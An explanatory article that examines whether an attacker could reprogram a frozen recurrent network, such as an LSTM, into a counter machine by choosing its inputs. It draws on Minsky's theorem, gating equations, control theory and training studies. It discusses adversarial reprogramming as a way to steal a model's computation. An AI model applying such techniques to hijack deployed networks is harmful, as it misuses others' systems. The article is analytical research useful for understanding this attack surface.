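# Making a trained recurrent network count by choosing its inputs

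## Recurrent networks, counters and programs given as inputs

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a sentence, and carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. Training sets the network's weights, the constants that determine how each new item combines with those numbers. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and a user controls only the inputs. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) suggested that choosing the inputs might be enough to make a trained recurrent network perform a quite different task. An attacker would look for inputs that make the network add one to a counter, subtract one, and react when the counter is at zero, and would then string those inputs together into programs. The suggestion takes up one paragraph of a paper about image classifiers.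 It draws on the design of recurrent networks and on a 1961 theorem about very simple computers.

### The networks

The simplest recurrent network computes, at each step t,

h_t = φ(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, a vector (an ordered list of numbers). If the network reads text, each word or piece of a word, called a token, has its own vector. The vector h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the previous step, and h_t is the new one. The matrices W and U and the vector b are the weights. The function φ acts on each number separately and is usually tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The state typically starts as all zeros, and a fixed rule called the readout turns the state or the output into an answer.

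Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that once training ends, a recurrent network can keep short-term memory only in its state, h. If the network is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while somebody chooses its inputs, any count it keeps must therefore be stored in h.

Practitioners rarely use this bare form, because the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps. The usual remedy is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It adds gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed by the network, that multiplies another signal and so lets it through or blocks it. With σ for the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and ∘ for multiplication entry by entry, the equations are:

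- forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)
- input gate: i_t = σ(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)
- output gate: o_t = σ(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)
- candidate value: g_t = tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)
- cell state: c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t-1} + i_t ∘ g_t
- output: h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

An LSTM carries both c and h from step to step, so "hidden state" here means both. The cell state, c, is the long-term store. Suppose one of its entries is 4.0, and at the next step the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate value 0.2. The new entry is 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.7. The forget gate removes a tenth of the stored value. This fraction, one minus the forget gate, is the leak. In exact arithmetic σ is always less than 1, so there is always some leak, though it can be tiny.

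The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell state:

- update gate: z_t = σ(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z)
- reset gate: r_t = σ(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r)
- candidate value: g_t = tanh(W_g (r_t ∘ h_{t-1}) + U_g x_t + b_g)
- state: h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ g_t

De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) list four differences between the GRU and the LSTM in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*. The GRU weights its candidate by one minus the gate that keeps the old value, while the LSTM has an independent input gate. The GRU also scales the old state by the reset gate before computing the candidate, which the LSTM does not do. The LSTM passes its stored value through tanh and then through an output gate, and the GRU has neither step. The first difference most clearly affects arithmetic, because a GRU's new state is a weighted average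 of the old state and the candidate, so it cannot keep all of the old value and add something to it.

Deleting φ from the simple network gives a linear recurrent layer, also known as a state-space layer, with the update h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t. In newer versions the matrices depend on the current input. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, describe growing interest in using these layers in language models, because a computer can work on many positions of a long sequence at once. Mamba, a popular variety, has nearly the same update as the LSTM's cell state, and Irie and Gershman call it a "cell-only LSTM". Unlike an LSTM's gates, Mamba's depend only on the current input or the last few inputs, not on the state. The same run of inputs therefore produces the same gates, whatever number the layer is holding.

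### Programs given as inputs

Most attacks on a network through its inputs aim to cause a mistake. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a classifier F and a legitimate input x, the attacker looks for the smallest change z that makes F(x + z) differ from F(x). The paper attacks an LSTM that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Changing an average of about 9 words, in reviews of about 71 words, made the LSTM misclassify all of some 2,000 reviews from its training set. The attack has to find new word changes for each review, and each set of changes produces one wrong label.

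An input program, which the security literature calls an adversarial program, fixes a whole function. Let F be what the network already computes and G the function the attacker would like it to compute. The attacker chooses a way of encoding each new case x together with a program θ as an input the network accepts, and a way of decoding the network's output. The aim is then to find a θ for which

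decode(F(encode(x, θ))) = G(x)

holds for all the cases of interest. The same θ serves for every x. Once Elsayed and colleagues had found a program, they did not need to know the right answer to a new case in order to get it from the network. They did this with six image classifiers, where θ was a frame of pixels around a small picture.

The size of the change to the input matters much less for an input program than for an adversarial example. The definition of an adversarial example that Papernot and colleagues use requires the smallest change, and many such attacks depend on people not noticing it. An input program can fill most of the input and look nothing like the data the network was built to read. Elsayed and colleagues hid some of their programs inside ordinary photographs, but concealment isn't part of the definition of an input program.

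They also showed that a program θ is useful only if it interacts nonlinearly with the input x in the network. If F were linear, with output v_1·x + v_2·θ, changing θ would shift the outputs for every x by the same amount and could not alter how the network treats x. Gated recurrent networks meet this condition because the input at step t helps to set the forget gate, which multiplies a number left behind by earlier inputs. In a counter, a purely linear layer can add one, since that is a constant shift, but reacting differently at zero requires nonlinearity.

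An attacker cannot add a small offset to a word, so *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) defines the program as a learned mapping from the new task's tokens to tokens in the network's own vocabulary. The method repurposed LSTMs and other text classifiers from one classification task to another.

A recurrent network receives its input in pieces, so some pieces can be data inputs, which carry the particular case, and others can be instruction inputs. Each instruction input is a fixed vector or token that makes the network perform one operation, whatever the current count. For example, an instruction input for "add one" has to work both when the count is 3 and when it is 300.

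### Counter machines

A counter machine is one of the simplest useful models of a computer. It has a fixed number of counters, each holding a non-negative whole number, and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter, or jump to another place in the list if a counter is at zero. The machine also keeps track of its place in the list. It cannot multiply or copy in one step, and it can only test whether a counter is at zero.

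The following program adds the content of counter A to counter B. Each instruction names the one that comes after it.

1. If A is zero, go to 4. Otherwise go to 2.
2. Subtract one from A. Go to 3.
3. Add one to B. Go to 1.
4. Stop.

With 2 in A and 3 in B at the start, the run goes like this:

| Step | Instruction | A afterwards | B afterwards | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2 | 3 | 1 |
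| 1 | 1: A is not zero | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2: subtract one from A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3: add one to B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1: A is not zero | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2: subtract one from A | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3: add one to B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 1: A is zero | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 4: stop | 0 | 5 | none |

B ends at 5 and A is empty. If A starts at n, the run takes 3n + 2 steps, but the program is four lines long for every n. The zero test makes this possible. A list of additions and subtractions with no jump would change B by the same amount whatever A held.

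Minsky (1961), in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"*, proved that two counters are enough for any computation. For any function T from whole numbers to whole numbers that a computer program can calculate, there is a list of instructions that starts with 2^n in the first counter and 0 in the second, and stops with 2^T(n) in the first and 0 in the second. The list uses only two kinds of instruction, "add one" and "subtract one, or go elsewhere if the counter is zero". If T has no value at n, the machine runs for ever.

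The proof packs several counters into one number using prime factors. *Minsky Did Theory* (2009), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, explains it for four counters a, b, c and d, which it stores as 2^a × 3^b × 5^c × 7^d. If a is 2, b is 1 and the others are 0, the first of the machine's two real counters holds 12. Adding one to c means multiplying by 5, which the machine does by repeatedly subtracting one from the first counter and adding five to the second until the first is empty. The second then holds 60, which is 2² × 3 × 5. To test whether c is zero, the machine moves the number from one counter to the other one unit at a time, using its place in the instruction list to keep track of the remainder on division by 5. For 12 the remainder is 2, so 5 is not a factor and c is zero. One real counter with these operations would not be enough, and even with two, the numbers grow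 so fast that the scheme is slow.

The theorem has two conditions. First, somebody has to supply the input as 2^n and read the answer off 2^T(n), and Minsky saw no way for the two-counter machine to turn its final 2^N into N. Second, the counters must have no upper limit. Minsky described them as of "unlimited size" in a filmed interview, Web of Stories' *Solving Post's unsolvable problem leads to the 'Minsky Machines'*, and modern definitions require the same. For example, Liu (2025), in *Perfect diffusion is TC^0*, gives each register "a single unbounded integer", then uses counter machines to show that a diffusion model can simulate any computer if nothing constrains what its network computes.

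Suppose instead that each of two counters stops at some maximum M, and the program has L instructions. The machine then has at most L × (M + 1)² states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. Every physical computer is also finite in this sense, and a machine that counts reliably to a few hundred could still run small programs. But Minsky's theorem does not apply to such a machine and gives no estimate of how much it could do.

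### The 2018 suggestion

Elsayed and colleagues discussed how attacks like theirs might extend beyond images to recurrent networks. Citing Minsky's 1961 paper, they listed the operations an attacker would need to induce: "increment counter, decrement counter, and change input attention location if counter is zero". If inputs could be found for these operations, they reasoned, an attacker could combine them to make the network perform various tasks. The theft of computing power that they already feared from image programs might then extend to more arbitrary work. They proposed this for future research and reported no experiment on a recurrent network.

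Their third operation, the conditional jump, is described for networks with attention, a mechanism that scores the different parts of an input and draws mostly on the parts with high scores. A network that could move its attention around a program in its input could return to an earlier instruction, as the adding program does each time it goes from instruction 3 back to instruction 1. A plain LSTM reads its input in order, so an attacker would have to produce a jump in some other way.

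Their stated reason for optimism was that recurrent networks, especially those with attention or memory, "can be Turing complete", meaning able to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trace this claim for ordinary recurrent networks to proofs by Siegelmann and Sontag in the 1990s. Those proofs assume infinitely precise numbers in the state and unlimited time to compute after the input has ended. One such construction stores a stack of binary digits in a single number g and pushes a zero by replacing g with g/4 + 1/4. In 32-bit arithmetic, it runs out of precision after roughly 15 zeros. Weiss and colleagues add that training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but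 not what a network trained for another purpose can be made to do.

The work that Elsayed and colleagues cited for Turing completeness is also quite different from an attacker's likely target. In *Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) built a network that answered questions about tables using ready-made operations, such as counting rows and taking differences. Training taught the network which operation to apply at each step, with the number of steps fixed in advance. They supplied these operations because the recurrent networks of the time were poor at arithmetic. A frozen LSTM has no built-in counter, so an attacker would have to find one in its weights.

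Running time is a separate difficulty, because a recurrent network ordinarily takes one step per input and stops when the inputs stop, whereas the adding program above needs more steps the larger A is. Weiss and colleagues note that two counters give a machine the full power of a computer only if it can run without a time limit. With one step per input symbol, a machine with any fixed number of counters can still check that a string consists of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, but it cannot recognise palindromes. An attacker who had found all three operations would therefore still need a way to keep supplying inputs until the computation finished.

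## Deciding what would count as success

An input program θ works if decode(F(encode(x, θ))) = G(x) for every case x. When G is a counting task, the input map (encode), the frozen network F or the readout (decode) could be doing the counting, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network did it.

In the image experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, the input map only put the frame around each picture. The readout was a fixed list pairing the classifier's labels with answers, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. But their general definition allows both to be any consistent conversion between the formats of the two tasks, so either could solve the new task instead of the network.

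### Right answers without counting

Suppose the task is to count the a's in a string of a's and b's. For the string abaa the answer is 3.

The input map may do the counting instead of the network. If the map counts three a's in the string and sends the network the number 3, a network that merely passes its input along will always be right. A less obvious version sends a different vector for the first, second and third a, which requires the map to keep track of how many a's have gone by. A map that always replaces a given letter with the same vector has no memory, so it cannot count.

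The readout may do the counting instead of the network. Suppose the network's state is a single number, h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t, and the input is 1 for a and 0 for b. The string abaa takes the state through 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625. In binary, 1.625 is 1.101, which is the string written backwards. A readout that converts the state to binary and adds up the digits gets 3. The string aaba also has three a's but leaves the state at 1.375, because the state stores the whole string and the a's are counted only in the readout. This readout also needs one more binary digit of precision for each letter, so in 32-bit arithmetic it fails after about 24 letters. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, list the precision of data and the readout of results among the first difficulties in modelling analog computation.

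Finally, the input program may be a table of answers. Suppose the task is to add one to a number from 1 to 10, and the program lists all ten numbers with their answers. A network that can find the matching entry gets every case right, but it has no answer for 11. Covering the numbers up to 1,000 would take 1,000 entries. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between memorisation, which requires a network to be accurate only on a finite set of samples, and approximation, which requires accuracy at every point of a region.

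The 2018 square-counting experiment cannot distinguish between these. Each picture had 1 to 10 identical squares in 16 possible positions, which allows only 58,650 different pictures. Elsayed and colleagues tested each program on 100,000 pictures after a search that had presented pictures millions of times, so the search had probably covered nearly all of the test pictures. The programs were right 97.6% to 99.99% of the time, depending on the network. This is strong evidence that they give right answers from 1 to 10, but it gives no information about larger numbers.

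### Conditions for a fair test

Let S(h, u) be the state that follows state h when the network reads input u. An experimenter looks for a fixed input p that means "add one", a fixed input m that means "subtract one", and a readout r, such that

r(S(h, p)) = r(h) + 1 and r(S(h, m)) = r(h) − 1

for every state h that the instructions can produce within the range of the test. (At the ends of the range, only the operation that stays inside it has to work.) An instruction may also be a fixed block of several inputs, in which case S covers the whole block.

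These equations constrain every step as well as the final answer. Weiss and colleagues define a binary counter similarly. They read part of the state as a binary number, with positive values as 1s and negative values as 0s, and require every step to increase that number, decrease it, reset it to zero or leave it unchanged.

The equations are not sufficient, because the network that stores its string satisfies the one for "add one" if r adds up binary digits. A fair test therefore needs some further conditions:

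- **One instruction input per operation.** The input for "add one" has to be the same at every count, however the network arrived there. If there are data inputs as well, the input map has to convert each symbol separately.
- **A fixed and simple readout.** A reasonable choice is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, rounded to the nearest whole number, with the same weights for every count. This rules out adding up binary digits.
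- **A stated range.** The experimenter should give the largest count, the longest sequence and the numerical precision.
- **Tests on longer sequences than the search used.** These should include different orders of instructions that lead to the same count.

The range matters because a network that can't count without limit may still count well within a limited range. A GRU passes a stored count through tanh at every step, which makes the count drift, and with finite precision it cannot count without bound. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes five designs for GRU counters, found by the AI model Astra, that all passed a test with counts of up to a few hundred and sequences of a fixed length. This is evidence about what a GRU can hold, but because Astra chose the weights, it doesn't show what an attacker could make a frozen GRU do by choosing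 its inputs.

One of those designs stores the count at a tiny scale, where tanh is almost a straight line. Suppose a simple tanh unit stores each count as 0.00001. A count of 300 is then 0.003, and each pass through tanh removes about 0.0009 of a count. Rounding to the nearest whole number still gives 300 for roughly 550 steps and then gives 299, so whether the unit can hold 300 depends on how long it has to.

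Longer tests catch small errors that add up. If every "add one" adds 1.01, a rounded readout is right for the first 49 instructions and wrong soon afterwards. Longer tests also catch binary counters that fail to carry into a new digit. As Weiss and colleagues observe, if a simple recurrent network had learned to count in binary, nothing in its training would teach it to carry into digits that the training never used. A search that stops at 7 (111 in binary) never tests the step to 8 (1000).

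A network could meet all of these conditions even if its training contributed nothing, so experimenters also need to run the same experiment on an untrained network with random weights as a control.

### Why steering is not counting

Control theory, the study of how to choose inputs that bring a system into a desired state, has a theorem that may seem to make the search unnecessary. A system is controllable if, for any two states, some input signal steers it from one to the other. In *Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sontag and Sussmann (1997) proved that continuous-time tanh networks are controllable whatever their recurrent weights, provided that the input weights meet a mild condition. The state x of these networks changes at the rate tanh(Ax + Bu), where u is the input.

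The condition on B in Sontag and Qiao's *Further Results on Controllability of Recurrent Neural Networks* is that no row is all zeros and no two rows are equal or exactly opposite. Each row holds the weights from the inputs to one unit, so every unit has to respond to the input differently. With a single input channel, the weights only have to be nonzero and differ in absolute value. Almost any matrix qualifies, so in principle one signal can drive a thousand-unit network of this kind to any state.

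Less is known about networks that move in discrete steps, as most trained networks do. In *Forward Accessibility for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Albertini and Dai Pra consider controllability too hard to study in these networks, so they prove a weaker property. Under certain conditions on the activation function and the input weights, the states reachable from any starting point contain a solid region of the state space exactly when the matrix [A, B] has full rank. Their result allows any real vector as an input. An attacker choosing from k tokens can reach at most k^t states in t steps, and these finitely many states cannot fill a region.

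Even complete controllability would not make the network a counter, because the right input generally depends on the current state. For example, a one-number network with a leak of a tenth follows h_t = 0.9 h_{t-1} + u_t. Moving it from n to n + 1 takes an input of 1 + 0.1n, which is 1.3 when the count is 3 and 31 when the count is 300. Whoever supplies the input must already know n, so that person is keeping the count and the network only displays it. The same input works at every count only if the leak is zero.

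The same dependence appears in the general formulas of Tamekue, Chen and Ching (2024), in *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs*. They wanted to find constant currents for brain stimulation that would move a network from a state x⁰ to a state x¹ in a time T. For a linear network with dynamics A, and under a condition on A and T, the input u has to satisfy

Bu = (e^{TA} − I)^{-1} A (x¹ − e^{TA} x⁰)

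The formula contains both the start and the target. For nonlinear networks, they give a similar formula that also contains both states and is approximately right over short times. They also describe a two-unit network that a varying input can steer anywhere, but that no constant input can move from zero to any other state in a particular time T. So controllability does not guarantee that a constant input exists for even one pair of start and target, and an instruction input has to work for many pairs.

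Control theorists call inputs closed loop if somebody chooses them after looking at the network's state or output, and open loop if they are fixed in advance. Requiring open-loop inputs does not solve the problem. The fixed list 1, 1.1, 1.2 takes the leaky network from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, but the order of the list encodes the count. Suppose a "subtract one" comes after the second input and brings the state from 2 back to 1. The next input on the list, 1.2, takes the state to 2.1 instead of 2.

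Some closed-loop control is acceptable, though. If a program has to jump when a counter is zero, a controller outside the network may need to read the result of the zero test and send the next instruction. This is fair as long as the controller receives only a yes or no and stores only its place in the program, which is all that a counter machine keeps outside its counters.

Finding an instruction input is closer to what control theorists call ensemble control, where the same controls must work for many starting states at once. *Exact ensemble controllability for neural differential equations via neural interpolation* (Gugat, 2026) proves that a single set of controls can take N different starting states exactly to N chosen targets, and finds the controls by solving a system of N linear equations. But those controls are the network's weights, which an attacker cannot change. Rodríguez Abella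 and colleagues contrast this newer kind of problem with older work that kept the weights constant and fed in a signal. Making a frozen network count combines the difficulties of both, since the weights are constant and the same signal must work from every count. Gugat's theorem also covers only the N states chosen in advance, so a solution for counts up to 100 may not work at 101.

### What a linear network can do

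The 2018 argument that an input program can only shift the output of a linear model also applies to recurrent networks. Without φ and the constant b, the state after t steps is

h_t = W^t h_0 + W^{t-1} U x_1 + … + W U x_{t-1} + U x_t

Each input appears only in its own term, so changing an instruction input adds the same vector to the final state whatever the data inputs are.

This is enough to add and subtract. If the state is one number, W is 1, and the two instructions contribute +1 and −1, the state always equals the number of additions minus the number of subtractions.

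A linear output cannot perform the zero test, however. After any fixed series of further inputs, it equals a + bn, where n is the count and a and b are constants. The test requires an output of 1 when n is 0, and 0 when n is 1 or 2. The values at 0 and 1 require b = −1, while the values at 1 and 2 require b = 0. One bend in the function is enough to fix this, since max(0, 1 − n) is 1 at zero and 0 at every larger whole number. Letting the weights depend on the current input, as Mamba does, does not fix it within one layer. Each input then multiplies the state by one quantity and adds another, so a fixed series of inputs still gives a + bn.

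The bend can also be in the readout, but then it comes too late to affect the run. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) analyses linear networks that add one for an opening bracket and subtract one for a closing bracket, with a separate zero check on the final state. This check can tell whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but not whether they are in a legal order. Both (()) and )( finish at zero. The count in )( drops to −1 on the way, but a linear network cannot treat negative counts differently from positive ones. A program that jumps at zero needs the result of its test during the run, so either the network must contain the bend or an outside controller must check the readout before sending the next instruction.

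### A graded list of claims

An experiment could support any of the following claims. They are roughly in order of difficulty, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Right answers up to N.** The readout gives the right number for every case in a stated range. A table of answers can achieve this, and the square-counting programs of 2018 came close to it with N = 10.
2. **Counting up.** One fixed input raises the readout by one from every count below N, including on sequences longer than those in the search. The tests have to include some inputs that should leave the count alone, because otherwise a state that merely tracks the number of steps would pass.
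3. **Counting up and down.** A second fixed input lowers the readout by one, and the order of the instructions makes no difference as long as the count stays in range. Three additions and then a subtraction should give 2, and so should an addition, a subtraction and two more additions.
4. **The zero test.** A fixed input produces one response when the count is zero and another at every count from 1 to N. The count has to survive the test, since the program will need it again. Telling 0 from 1 is likely to be harder than telling 0 from 100.
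5. **Branching.** The result of the zero test changes which operation happens next. The experimenter has to say whether the network makes this choice itself or an outside controller makes it from a yes or no.
6. **A combined program.** The operations work together on a complete task, such as emptying counter A into counter B. This takes two counters in the same hidden state, and changing one must not disturb the other. The program has to stay the same as the starting number in A grows, and it has to work for starting numbers that played no part in the search.

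## Choosing a network whose state can hold a count

A frozen network can count only if its hidden state can hold a number that changes by the same amount at every "add one". In some architectures, the update equations prevent this for any choice of inputs. Weiss and colleagues worked out which architectures these are, assuming finite precision and one step per input symbol.

### Which update rules can count

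An LSTM can count in its cell state, which follows c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t-1} + i_t ∘ g_t. To count, the network sets the forget gate f and the input gate i to 1 and the candidate g to +1 or −1. To keep the count unchanged, it sets f to 1 and i to 0. To reset the count, it sets both gates to 0. These gate values are at the ends of the sigmoid's range, where it is nearly flat and small errors in its input hardly matter. Weiss and colleagues therefore expected training to find and keep such a solution fairly easily.

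The LSTM's output shows the count only through tanh(c). This is enough for a zero test, since tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is 0.76. But once c reaches about 10, tanh(c) rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so counts of 10 and 11 look the same. An experimenter who wants the count is better off reading it from c.

A simple recurrent network can also count if it uses the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues give each counter two entries in the state, one for additions and one for subtractions, and test whether their difference is zero. These networks are hard to train because their gradients tend to explode.

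A tanh unit can count accurately only over a limited range. Suppose a unit follows h_t = tanh(h_{t-1} + 0.01), where each "add one" should raise h by 0.01. Rounded to the nearest step, the count is correct up to 15 but one too low at 16. The unit levels off at about 0.305, so the count can't go much past 30 however many inputs follow. Training could make the steps small enough for the counts it covers, but larger counts would still fall outside the range where the unit is accurate.

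The GRU's update can be rearranged as

h_t − h_{t-1} = (1 − z_t)(g_t − h_{t-1})

In a GRU, the old value stays unchanged if the gate z is 1, and the candidate g replaces it if z is 0. For equal steps with z in between, g must always exceed the current value h by the same amount. For example, with z = 0.9 and a step of 0.01, g has to be h + 0.1. The candidate must therefore contain the current count, even though it is the output of a tanh, which is nonlinear. The gate also has to stay at a precise value on the steep part of the sigmoid. And because g lies between −1 and 1, so does the state. Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could count within these bounds by halving a stored value at every symbol. But it cannot reverse the halving, so counting down would take a second counter.

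A tanh network might instead keep its count as a binary number in the signs of several units. Weiss and colleagues proved that no simple tanh network can do this for a counter of three or more digits if it uses one input for "up" and another for "down". The twos digit is set by the sign of a sum of two parts, one from the old state and one from the input. From 1 (001), "up" leads to 2 (010) and "down" to 0 (000), so "up" must contribute more to this digit than "down" does. From 3 (011), "up" leads to 4 (100) and "down" to 2 (010), so "up" must contribute less. Each input contributes the same amount at every count, so the network cannot meet both requirements. The proof holds for any weights, including those of a frozen network. It does not cover instructions made of several inputs in a row, because the state passes through tanh between inputs.

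An LSTM with finite precision cannot count forever, although Weiss and colleagues call its counting "unbounded". A state of B bits has at most 2^B configurations, so any fixed network of finite precision is a finite-state machine, as Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision are exactly as powerful as such machines. Only the number format limits an ideal LSTM counter, whereas the activation function stops a tanh network's count early. A counter that adds 1 in 32-bit floating point gets stuck at 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number and the sum rounds back down. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, it gets stuck at 256.

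### Why the Turing-completeness proof is a poor guide

An LSTM counter stores a count in the size of a number. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, stored a whole tape in a number's digits. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and they split the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks. Each stack is a fraction q in base 4, with its top symbol just after the point. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Their activation function, written here as clip, leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers larger ones to 1. The stack operations are then:

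- put a 0 on top: q becomes q/4 + 1/4
- put a 1 on top: q becomes q/4 + 3/4
- read the top symbol: clip(4q − 2)
- remove the top symbol s: q becomes 4q − 2s − 1
- test for an empty stack: clip(4q), which is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise

A stack with a 1 above a 0 is stored as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Reading the top gives clip(1.25) = 1, and removing the 1 leaves 0.25, which is a stack with a single 0. The base-4 digits 0 and 2 never occur, so there is a gap between fractions with a 0 on top and fractions with a 1 on top, which makes one clipped sum enough to tell them apart.

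Siegelmann and Sontag estimate that 1,058 units are enough for a universal network. The simulation takes about four network steps for each step of the Turing machine. Their earlier proof, *Turing computability with neural nets* (1991), used a unary encoding that made the simulation exponentially slower.

A stack of n symbols needs about 2n bits of precision, two per symbol, while a count of n needs only about log₂ n. Removing a symbol from the stack also multiplies any error in q by 4, so an error of one millionth exceeds a quarter after nine removals. In a counter without a leak, an error stays the same size until another one adds to it. An attacker who must use a trained network's weights as they are is therefore more likely to find a counter than a tape.

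### Counters that training produced

Weiss and colleagues also tested whether networks learn to count through ordinary training. A network can recognise the language aⁿbⁿ, which is n a's followed by n b's, with one counter. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds n c's, their construction uses two. They trained single-layer LSTMs and GRUs, each with 10 dimensions, until the networks classified every string in a held-out set correctly. They also generated 1,000 random test strings for each language, with n up to 200 or 150 and the length of each block within two letters of n.

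| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ, trained up to n = 100 | Right up to n = 256 | Accepts an extra b once n exceeds 38 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ, trained up to n = 50 | Right up to n = 100 | Already accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |
| Random strings, aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 87.0% |
| Random strings, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTM's cell state for aⁿbⁿ showed entries that rose during the a's and fell during the b's. The pattern was clear even on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, which the LSTM misclassified. The LSTM for aⁿbⁿcⁿ had two such entries. The GRU had no clear counter, and its state became erratic after about 1,750 steps on the long string.

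The LSTM's mistakes came from gates that never quite reached 0 or 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. After 100 a's and 100 b's, the counter is at 1 instead of 0, and one more b brings it almost to 0. This matches the LSTM's behavior beyond n = 256, where it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹.

Even tanh networks can learn to count over a limited range. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) describes simple recurrent networks that counted up and down and copied and stored counts. Some kept this information in paths through the state space that were sensitive to slight displacements.

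Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on these languages long before Weiss and colleagues did, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*. As far as Gers and Schmidhuber knew, LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ. According to cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, a reproduction of their experiments, the network had to predict at every step which symbols could legally come next, including an end marker. For aⁿbⁿ, the end marker becomes legal exactly when the count returns to zero, so the network has to learn to test for zero as well as to count.

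A follow-up paper, *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber, 2002), used a different training method. Its LSTM was trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ only up to n = 10 and was correct for n up to 1,000 and more. Weiss and colleagues trained their LSTM on examples up to n = 50, and it failed soon after n = 100. Networks of the same general type can therefore differ greatly in how far they count, so an experimenter should measure the range of the particular network.

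An LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ is probably the easiest network to start with, because the letters a and b already work as "add one" and "subtract one". But in training, every a came before every b, so it is unclear whether an a still adds one after a b. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM can make its counting depend on its state. When they taught one the language aⁿbaⁿ, the network had to count up on each a before the b and down on each a after it, so a could not serve as an "add one" input in every state.

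Training on ordinary text can also produce something like a counter. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, examined LSTMs that predicted text one character at a time. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed slowly with every character until the next line break. This cell tracks the position in the line, but its value may not fall by the same amount at each character, so it may not strictly be a counter.

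A network trained on brackets might also contain counters. The 2023 paper that derived the conditions for exact bracket counting in linear networks also trained such networks, but they generally didn't meet those conditions and failed on long sequences. The completion task in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) uses two types of bracket, which counters alone can't handle. In the string ([)], both types balance and neither closes too early, but the order is illegal. A network trained on one type of bracket is therefore a better candidate.

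### A transformer that counts characters

The most detailed study of counting in a large language model concerns a transformer, not a recurrent network. A transformer has no fixed-size hidden state to update at each step, and it can look back at all earlier tokens through attention. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. For widths from 15 to 150 characters, it put the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

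The researchers averaged the model's internal activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encoded one count with the part for another, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. The representation was not exact, and probes trained to read the count had a typical error of about 5 characters.

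Gurnee and colleagues explain that a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without large numbers. On a straight line, 150 equal steps would need either very large numbers or very small gaps. Several attention heads compute the estimate together by looking back to the last line break, multiplying the number of tokens since then by an average length of about 4 characters, and correcting for long and short tokens.

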